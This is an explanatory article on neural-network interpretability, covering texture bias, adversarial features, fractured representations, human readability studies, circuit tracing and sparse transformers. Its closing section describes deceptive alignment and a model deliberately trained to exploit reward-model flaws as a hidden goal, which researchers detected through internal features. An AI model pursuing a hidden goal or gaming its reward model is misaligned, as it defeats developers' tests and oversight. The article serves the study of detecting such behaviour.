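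Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the hybrids and with how shape bias is measured. Many hybrids were hard to recognise at all, and people agreed poorly about which texture they contained. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. With all 1,000 names allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of hybrids and the texture in 21%. With the choice restricted to a few categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one, although the networks and pictures were the same.

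Kim and colleagues made a new set of pictures that isolate shape or texture, using categories that people easily recognise by one or the other, such as hourglasses by shape and strawberries by texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet correctly named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they can evidently recognise both. But the researchers chose shape categories that are easy to identify by shape, so the 46% may not hold for typical objects.

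The size of the texture bias depends heavily on how researchers measure it. It is better established that training can change the bias. According to Burgert and colleagues, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced it mainly to the training objective and to how training alters the photographs, and less to architecture. In Burgert and colleagues' own tests, a ResNet-50 trained on medical images relied more on colour than one trained on everyday photographs, and one trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

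### Computing a shape and deciding by texture

A network can prefer texture in a conflict and still do well without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has to choose between "cat" and "elephant". A cat's shape adds 2 to the cat score and a cat's fur adds 5, and an elephant's shape and skin do the same for the elephant score. Softmax then gives:

| Picture | Cat score | Elephant score | Probability of "cat" |
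|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 7 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Cat with its texture removed | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Cat with elephant skin | 2 | 5 | 5% |

Geirhos and colleagues tested a case similar to the last row, and Burgert and colleagues tested one similar to the second. In all three rows, the network has a good shape feature that a probe could read. Shape adds to the correct class's score when the cues agree, as they nearly always do in photographs, but texture outweighs it when they conflict.

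This resolves the apparent contradiction with curve detectors. The evidence for those neurons shows that InceptionV1 computes curvature and that later layers use it as input, but not how much weight curvature gets relative to fur when the network classifies an image. If curve neurons also help detect fur, as has been suggested, some of their output may even contribute to detecting texture.

A feature can also be present without affecting the output. For example, probes can recover the count from the final layer of the image-counting networks, but it has no effect on their output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore says researchers should specify whether they claim that a feature is linearly decodable or that later computation uses it. Testing the second claim requires intervening on the layer's activations. Burgert and colleagues summarise earlier work as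 showing that the deeper layers of classifiers contain shape features, but that the networks don't consistently use them to classify.

The hybrids and the shuffled photographs alter the image, so they show which properties of a picture drive the answer, but not which neurons carry those properties. Connecting the properties to neurons would require silencing curve neurons, or the directions that carry curves, and measuring how the shape bias changes.

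Texture bias doesn't undermine claim A, since people can decode shape from a network that prefers texture. But it complicates claim B, because a network can use a feature on ordinary photographs and barely use it when shape and texture conflict. It is little evidence against claim C, because people have words for textures such as fur and elephant skin.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Some useful features are invisible to people. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these exploit patterns that do predict the label, whereas researchers had mostly treated them as flaws in the network.

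Take two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an adversary has chosen the worst small change $\delta$ for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

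A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but small changes can destroy or reverse the correlation.

A very faint pattern can predict a label well. Suppose that images have 3,072 pixel values, each with random noise of about 10 brightness levels. Images of the first class also contain a checkerboard of plus and minus 1 level, and images of the second class contain the reverse checkerboard. Nobody could see either pattern, but a neuron could detect them by multiplying each value by the first checkerboard's sign at that position and adding up the results. The sum would include $+3072$ or $-3072$ from the checkerboard and only about $10\sqrt{3072} \approx 554$ from the noise, so the neuron would almost never be wrong. An adversary could reverse its answer by changing each value by 2 levels, which would also be invisible.

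To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only these features would be useful. They took a photograph $x$, picked a target class $t$ at random, and used an ordinarily trained classifier $C$ to find a slightly altered copy that it would assign to the target:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_C(x', t).$$

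They then labelled the altered photograph $t$. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", so the labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on this set, and it reached good accuracy on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Because the targets were random, the visible content of the training pictures was almost useless for predicting their labels. The new network must have learned from the tiny changes. If those changes had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, they would not have helped the new network classify unaltered photographs. So the patterns that lead the first classifier to label a photograph "cat" must also occur in real pictures of cats.

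Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set for the opposite purpose, starting with a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. For each photograph, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in that classifier's last hidden layer. The adjusted images kept the features that the classifier used and left the others uncorrelated with the photograph's label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way also had considerable resistance to adversarial changes. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The data therefore affects which kind of feature forms, even if the training method stays the same.

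These results fit the earlier account of credit. Changes to an input that fool one network often fool another trained independently, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the networks having learned similar non-robust features. Universality therefore doesn't guarantee that people can name the features that networks share.

Ilyas and colleagues warn that constraints added to make an explanation clearer to people can hide features that the network relies on. For example, feature visualization produces readable pictures of a network's features, but the constraints it uses to suppress fine repeating patterns may remove the very patterns a neuron responds to.

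#### What later work changed

Some adversarial examples don't exploit a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this, citing another researcher's examples, from which a new network could learn nothing general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of trained weights.

Other researchers questioned how unfamiliar the useful features are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small but very predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people might be able to name some of these features, although a fragile nose detector would still be easy to fool.

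*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones outside the kind of training that produced them. If they were, other training methods should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The paper's argument limits the original experiment's conclusion without overturning it, because that experiment found non-robust features in a classifier trained on labels.

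Non-robust features count most directly against claim C, since a network can reach good accuracy with features that nobody can describe. They also show a limit of the usual evidence for claims A and B, because probes for named properties can succeed everywhere and still miss these features completely. The experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features when visible features are also available.

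### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network may also compute something easy to name in a way that is hard to follow. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent tends to produce such networks. They challenge the hope that good internal representations develop on their own as data and computing power grow.

The study used small networks that each draw a single picture. A network receives a pixel's coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting a neuron's activation at every position therefore shows its complete behaviour. Nobody could do this for a neuron in InceptionV1, because there are far too many possible photographs.

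One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software then randomly altered the networks that generated those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and showed the offspring. Visitors could also continue from each other's published pictures. Nobody set a goal for the site, and one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

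Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. Gradient descent failed on the evolved network's irregular wiring, so they first rewrote that network as a regular stack of layers that performs exactly the same computation. They gave this stack new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel, and the resulting skull looks identical to the evolved one.

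In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct activation patterns. The trained network's neurons show a patchwork of fine stripes and blotches that hardly resemble a skull. None of its 12 inner layers represents the two halves as symmetric, and the symmetry appears only at the output.

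Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink, while most of the skull stays the same. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. They chose the published examples to show each network at its best, and also released the complete set.

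#### Fractured and entangled

They call the trained network's representation *fractured* because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job separately. For a perfectly symmetric picture (the skull is only nearly symmetric), a unified network could compute

$$f(x,y) = g(|x|,\, y),$$

where a single function $g$ draws both halves. A fractured network would use one function for $x < 0$ and a different one for $x \ge 0$. If both functions fit the target, the outputs and the loss are the same in the two cases, so the loss gives gradient descent no reason to prefer the unified version. The difference shows when a weight changes. A change to $g$ alters both halves together, while a change to one of the separate functions alters only its own half.

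A representation is *entangled* if things that should vary independently affect each other. Kumar and colleagues found clear examples in a network trained to draw an apple, where weights that change the apple's size also change its stem. By contrast, in an evolved network that draws an apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Entanglement is related to polysemanticity. Fracture is nearly the opposite problem, where a network has several mechanisms for the same thing.

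Something similar may happen in larger networks. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of OthelloGPT that found many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would use one rule for trapped discs anywhere on the board. Probes recover the board state from OthelloGPT almost perfectly, so a property can be easy to decode even if the network computes it with many special-case rules.

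The evidence from chatbots is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such questions right. A wrong answer can have many causes, and either kind of representation can produce a right one, as the two skulls show.

### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that a network trained on one picture doesn't need to learn that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues reply that each pixel, not the whole picture, is an example, and that the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. They also found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. This partly answers the objection, but a network trained on both halves of the skull in full can fit them without using the fact that the left half predicts the right. They acknowledge that training one network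 on many skulls might unify the scattered representations, and leave this for future work. Modular addition gives some reason for hope, since networks that have to predict sums missing from the training set can form clean waves.

These networks are also unusual because they take coordinates as inputs and their neurons use sine waves, bell curves and other functions, some of which make symmetry very easy to express. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ReLU alone and still saw disorder, including fine patterns that cancel out in the output. But those networks still took coordinates as inputs, and a network that receives photographs has a very different problem to solve.

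The disorder might also come from looking at individual neurons when the features are directions across many neurons. The researchers plotted the main directions of variation in each layer, and these looked slightly tidier than the neurons but nowhere near as tidy as the evolved network. They also changed the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the trained network's skull still lost its shape. This is fairly good evidence that the disorder isn't just a rotation of tidy features. It doesn't rule out that a better set of directions, such as a larger dictionary of overlapping ones, would look tidier.

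People's choices complicate the comparison most. Picbreeder's visitors favoured pictures they found interesting, and people like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull. The researchers also chose the skull from thousands of published pictures. Kumar and colleagues claim only that a much more orderly network with the same output exists, not that Picbreeder is a better training method. They think the order of discovery matters because later pictures could build on existing symmetry. In support, they cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as targets, produced more bloated networks than the originals.

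I find it convincing that low loss doesn't guarantee an orderly network, since three pictures are enough to show that. They can't show how often large networks are disorderly, so I think the general hypothesis is still open. The judgement of order is also mostly visual. Fracture in this sense doesn't have to make a network unreadable. InceptionV1 learned ten curve detectors separately, one for each orientation, where a unified design might have one mechanism and a way to rotate it, yet those ten detectors are among the best understood neurons in any network.

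The skulls don't contradict claim A, because the symmetry can be fully decoded from the trained network's output. They count against claim B for that network, since its neurons and main directions affect the picture but mostly don't correspond to anything we can name. If such networks were typical, claim C would fail even where every task is simple to describe.

### Breeding pictures without people

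Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replacing its visitors with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The models chose parent pictures, published new ones and rated each other's work. One run produced a skull, cruder than the original Picbreeder skull, and the researchers varied each weight in the network that generated it.

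This network fell between the two earlier ones. Most of its altered pictures still looked like skulls and changed fairly smoothly, unlike those from the network trained by gradient descent. But changing a single weight never cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. So human visitors may not be needed to avoid the worst disorder, though they may have helped separate the parts neatly.

This is a loose comparison based on one skull. Earle and colleagues point out that their network also evolved its own wiring, while the network trained by gradient descent had a fixed architecture, and that the skulls differed to begin with. They displayed the weights that changed the picture most, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best. This difference in selection alone could make the new network look less orderly than the original.

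### Adding a reward for order

Gradient descent can also produce more orderly versions of these networks if researchers change what it minimises. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw the Picbreeder butterfly while a second network, an autoencoder, tried to compress and reconstruct its activations. (UFO stands for unified factored organizer, their name for the autoencoder.) If $r_k$ lists one neuron's normalised activations at all $n$ positions and $\hat r_k$ is the reconstruction, the loss for a network with $K$ neurons is

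$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat r_k - r_k\rVert^2 .$$

The autoencoder compresses each neuron's whole activation pattern into two numbers, so it can reconstruct only simple, regular patterns well. The researchers updated it only on the activations it already reconstructed best, to keep it from adapting to the irregular patterns. Ordinary training again produced a disorderly butterfly, but with the extra term, the neurons' patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry much better.

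A test on modular division gave a less subjective measure. For a transformer with weight decay, adding the autoencoder cut the median number of steps needed to generalise to new problems by a factor of about 12 over eight random starts. Without weight decay, it cut the number by a factor of more than 100. These figures leave out the work of training the autoencoder.

The extra term explicitly rewards regular inner features. The orderly butterfly therefore shows that gradient descent can reach such a solution when the loss rewards it, but it isn't an example of a network that is interpretable by default. In modular division, the transformer trained with weight decay alone also developed regular patterns, but in a typical run it needed about 79,000 steps to generalise, long after it had fitted its training examples.

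## How much of an ordinarily trained network can be read

The orderly butterfly needed an extra term in the loss. Claim C is that people can understand nearly everything computed by a network trained without such a term. Testing this requires measuring how often people understand neurons or features that nobody selected for clarity, and how much of the network's computation the understood parts account for.

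### Guessing what excites a random neuron

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 randomly chosen neurons from nine image networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, and two CLIP networks trained on 400 million samples instead of ImageNet's roughly one million.

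There were reasons to expect the larger networks to be easier to understand. A network with more neurons has less need to store several features in each one, and earlier work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

The task was the two-choice test of Borowski and colleagues, in which guessing is right half the time. Thirty people judged each neuron after seeing nine pictures that strongly excited it and nine that excited it least. In the easiest version, the two new photographs to choose between came from the extremes of the neuron's activations over ImageNet.

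Participants who had seen photographs as examples chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it was unrelated to how well people understood their neurons from photographs. People did worse overall when the examples were synthetic visualizations, and worst on the more accurate networks.

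Someone could score 80% by fully understanding 60% of the neurons and guessing on the rest. The researchers then gave people a harder version of the task for two networks, using new photographs with slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic visualizations it fell close to chance. Neurons that people had found easy in the first version weren't reliably easy in the harder one. People can therefore often recognise the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly without being able to predict its response to others.

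This differs from curve neuron 3b:379, whose response falls gradually as the image becomes a poorer example of a curve. That neuron may be unusually clear, but its investigators also had months to study it, using drawn stimuli and the network's weights, while these participants had only 18 pictures. Some of the errors may therefore come from poor explanations rather than from neurons that can't be explained.

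### Pointing to where a feature is active

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They replaced the nine strongly exciting pictures with pictures that excited the neuron about as much as the average photograph, which should have left participants guessing. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because they could rule out the photograph that looked like the least exciting pictures. Measured from these baselines, the vision transformer came out ahead of the ResNet-50, although its raw score was lower. (Knowing what leaves a neuron silent is also knowledge about the neuron, so subtracting the whole baseline may be too strict.)

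In their own test, the researchers used six vision transformers and took directions from sparse autoencoders, rather than neurons, as the features. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to classifying it. Participants saw a synthetic visualization of a feature and nine photographs with heat maps of where it was active. They then clicked the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Clicking a spot with average activation scored 50, and clicking the peak scored 100. In a second task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then computed how similar different people's descriptions were.

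| Network | Training | Location score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four general-purpose networks scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size. How well a network performed on other tasks didn't predict how well participants understood it. Participants did better with features that were active in a small area, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, was easier to understand than DINOv2. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for location and agreement.

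Six networks are too few to establish what makes features readable, and selecting features by their importance for naming ImageNet objects may have favoured the networks trained on labels. But both this study and that of Zimmermann and colleagues found that more capable networks were no easier for people to understand, even though the two teams used different tasks and one tested neurons while the other tested directions.

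Automatic measures can't yet replace these experiments. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared established measures of how interpretable a vision dictionary is and found that they did not correlate with each other or with a score that the researchers had checked in a study with people.

### Readable features and unread computation

In language models, dictionary features are usually easier to understand than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, while the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

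This kind of test can only sample features that the dictionary contains. Suppose that every feature in a dictionary had a clear meaning, but the dictionary captured only half of what a layer does. Its features would get a perfect score, and half of the computation would still be unexplained. (A high score doesn't show that the model learned the features either, since dictionaries for random networks can score well too.)

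To measure how much a dictionary leaves out, researchers can put it in the place of the part it describes and see how well the model still works. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic. After the attention step, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons called an MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), which processes the activations at each position. The researchers replaced the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. If $x^{\ell}$ holds the activations that enter layer $\ell$, the features there have activations

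$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big),$$

where JumpReLU outputs zero until the total passes a threshold. The prediction for the MLP's output adds up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

The first test used a small 18-layer model and a dictionary of 10 million features. With all its MLPs replaced, the model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

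A 50% match is compatible with fairly good predictions at each layer, because errors compound. The model has 17 layers with an MLP, and if each replacement independently preserved the right answer 96% of the time, all 17 would do so with probability $0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$. The normalised reconstruction error, which is zero for a perfect prediction, was about 11.5% for this model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, it was 21.7% with 30 million features.

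Larger dictionaries reduced the error, but a dictionary can predict the activations well while computing them differently from the model. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in a version rebuilt from features. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

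These figures also leave out attention, which the method reuses from the original model without explaining it. So the share of a model's computation that people can read must be smaller than the reconstruction errors alone suggest.

### How often tracing gives a satisfying answer

To explain a particular output, the researchers fix the attention patterns as they were for that prompt and add back whatever the dictionary missed as *error nodes*. Each feature's total is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error nodes. A diagram called an attribution graph shows which features contributed to which. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph doesn't show where they come from. In one published example, 61% of the influence reaching the output started at input tokens, and the rest started at error nodes.

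*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

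Lindsey and colleagues found such graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, the discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is an informal estimate by the method's inventors, on prompts they chose, but it is one of the few published estimates of how often an explanation succeeds. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure for its much more capable recent models.

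The failures have several causes. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the correct option. It didn't explain how the model identified that option as correct, because this happened in the attention patterns. According to the overview of related work in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), later researchers made progress on explaining attention but usually didn't obtain simple circuits for it.

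In another case, the model refused a badly misspelled request for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin. The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and it answers a question partly because other features have suppressed them.

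Features can be too narrow for a simple explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so they group related features by hand. Human labels can also be wrong. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, so the researchers could check what each feature responds to on all of them. They found that they had mislabelled some features when they had only text examples to go by. One feature they had labelled as detecting sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

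Other researchers have automated part of the work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the features, and the model recovered the intermediate step for 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the descriptions as well, and found groups of features responsible for the harmful advice that one prompt gets from a version of Llama 3.1. Automation lets researchers trace many more outputs, but it can't recover computation that the features don't capture.

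### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the training instead. In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each update, kept only the largest weights in each matrix:

$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w & \text{if } |w| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest in its matrix,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

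They lowered $k$ gradually during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with every other component held at its average activation. At a similar training loss, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections in sparse models as in ordinary ones. Some of this reduction follows directly from the constraint, because any given set of neurons has fewer connections in a sparse network.

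The circuits themselves are better evidence. The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive output for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, while removing everything else did not.

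A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average and predicted that the network would then close nested lists wrongly. Predicting an unexpected mistake is a much harder test of an explanation than describing examples the network has already processed. The network made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

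*Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that researchers in 2015 and 2016 had already found neurons that track quotation marks and brackets in ordinary recurrent networks, an older type of language model. Such features therefore form without any constraint on the weights. The constraint makes the wiring short enough for a person to follow from input to output.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They studied three simple-looking circuits by hand, which took about a day each. In the harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

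#### Testing random weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by sampling nonzero weights at random from the MLPs. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule describing the places in a text where the weight matters. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss with the weight removed, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight kept only where rule $f$ applies. The rule recovers a fraction

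$$\frac{L_{\varnothing} - L_f}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

of the weight's effect. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule recovered at least 75%, the opposite rule recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The researchers then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
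|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The first column shows how easily a description can appear to work on the text that inspired it. On new text, almost no descriptions of weights in ordinary models still worked. But judging an ordinary model by single weights puts it at a disadvantage, since its features may be directions across many neurons. The 0.4% therefore doesn't mean that people can understand only 0.4% of Pythia. Even in sparse models, most weights had no short description that passed, although the share that did rose to roughly a quarter among the weights with the largest effects.

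### Training with named concepts

A cheaper approach gives a network the concepts in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. It then added a module just before the output layer that splits the final activations $h$ into labelled concepts, an unlabelled part $u$ and a remainder $r$. In outline, if concept $k$ has strength $c_k$ and direction $v_k$, the score for token $y$ is

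$$z_y = W_y \cdot h = \sum_k c_k\,(W_y \cdot v_k) \;+\; W_y \cdot u \;+\; W_y \cdot r ,$$

so anyone can read off exactly how much each concept contributed.

The module adds 4% more parameters. Its effect on the loss was small and didn't grow across a thousandfold range of computing budgets. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. By the company's own measures, larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

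Training explicitly rewards the network for matching concept labels. The small tradeoff may also reflect how little of the network the method constrains. The split explains how concepts determine the output, but not how the many layers before it compute them.

Weight-sparse training shows that networks with much simpler wiring exist and that ordinary training doesn't find them, but neither project shows that ordinary networks are unreadable. It is less clear why the simpler networks need so much compute. Ordinary networks may be efficient partly because they use the same weights for many purposes, in which case their tangled wiring helps them perform well. But some of the extra compute is due to inefficient software and to neurons that stop working during training, and Gao and colleagues expect to reduce both.

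### What a clean inspection is worth

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing how they behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such tests aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. Examining the model's internal features could reveal what the tests miss. If meaningful features form without being trained for, people can examine them in a finished model even if its developers didn't plan for it.

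In one encouraging example, Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Features for these flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, including unrelated ones. The model answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, but answered "vegetables" when the researchers suppressed the features. A finding like this is informative no matter how much of the model remains unread. But the researchers knew about the hidden goal before they started, which made it much easier to find.

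An inspection that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability $p$, and an inspection would detect the danger with probability $d$ if it existed. If there are no false alarms, the probability of danger after a clean inspection is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}.$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $d = 90\%$, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem to about 1.1%. With $d = 25\%$, the probability falls only to 7.7%. Both values of $d$ are invented, and the share of prompts with a satisfying graph isn't a detection rate. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that their own method is quite likely to miss the computation that matters, so finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe. Judging by the garbled request, detection may be worst on unusual inputs, which are often the ones a safety inspector cares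 about most.

#### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network. Simon and colleagues argued in 2026 that the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is therefore complexity rather than opacity. On a page of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerge without anyone programming them. Biologists have learned a great deal about organisms without a complete account of any of them. The same page presents replications of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, so the method doesn't depend on one laboratory's judgement.

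Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and ordinary networks may use the same basic circuits. If they do, researchers could learn to recognise these circuits in readable models as capable as GPT-3 and then look for them in stronger models. They also suggest training a sparse counterpart of a powerful model on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception, instead of trying to explain everything the powerful model does.

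Sceptics doubt that better tools will be enough. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a May 2025 essay. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded in 2023 that greater capability doesn't automatically bring interpretability, so developers who want it have to train for it. Madsen and colleagues, whose company sells an alternative, argued in August 2026 that current tools are used to explain models that nobody trained to have valid explanations. Gao and colleagues are much more hopeful, but even they raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

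The two sides disagree mainly about the part of the computation that nobody can read yet. If it consists of more features like the known ones, larger dictionaries and a good method for attention should steadily shrink the unread part. If much of it has no short description, as with the fine stripes in the trained skull network, better tools would only describe the rest more accurately. Falling reconstruction errors somewhat favour the first view, although larger dictionaries also split concepts into narrower features.

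Inspectors can find out how much weight to give a clean result without settling this. They can plant known problems in copies of a model, as with the chocolate preference, and have people who don't know what was planted search for them. The share of planted problems these people find is an estimate of $d$, at least for problems like the planted ones.
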